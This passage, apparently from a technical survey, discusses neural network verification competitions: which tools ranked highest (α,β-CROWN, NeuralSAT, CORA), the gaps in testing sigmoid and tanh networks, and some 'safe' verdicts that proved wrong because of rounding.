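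The robot network had 25 parameters, so even the smallest network in the table is 160 times as large. Kaulen and colleagues list nearly the same figures for yolo as for nn4sys. The yolo figures look like a copying error, since yolo takes images of 8,112 numbers and nn4sys has at most 308 inputs.

These results do not show how well the tools handle sigmoids alone, because every network also contains ReLU neurons. In ml4acopf, the sigmoids are in an added part that measures how badly a prediction violates the rules of the grid, not in the part that makes the predictions. The dist-shift networks have 792 inputs, but 784 of these are probably the pixels of a fixed image, so only eight would vary. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed two of the four sets, nn4sys and yolo.

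Still, the ranking shows which techniques work. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Of these tools, NeuralSAT, which came second, is closest in design to NeVer. It learns clauses from failed attempts, as HySAT did, but uses an abstraction of the network to check whether each partial choice is possible.

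The developers of α,β-CROWN list tanh among the functions it supports, but the 2025 competition did not test this, as none of its 25 sets contains a tanh network. The digit experiment by Grundt and colleagues is a more direct test for networks with only sigmoids in their hidden layers. In it, iSAT proved about a third of the local properties on networks with up to 1,176 hidden neurons. These networks are far larger than the 20-neuron networks of the early solvers, but the properties cover only tiny changes to single images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026, again with standard formats and hardware.

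The 2025 competition also raised doubts about some "safe" verdicts. Every query in one set had a hidden violation, so "safe" was always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT reported "safe" for 12 of these queries and CORA, the tool in fourth place, for 18. The organizers counted these answers as errors only when they accepted violations that were off by up to a millionth. They had found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs for their "safe" verdicts.
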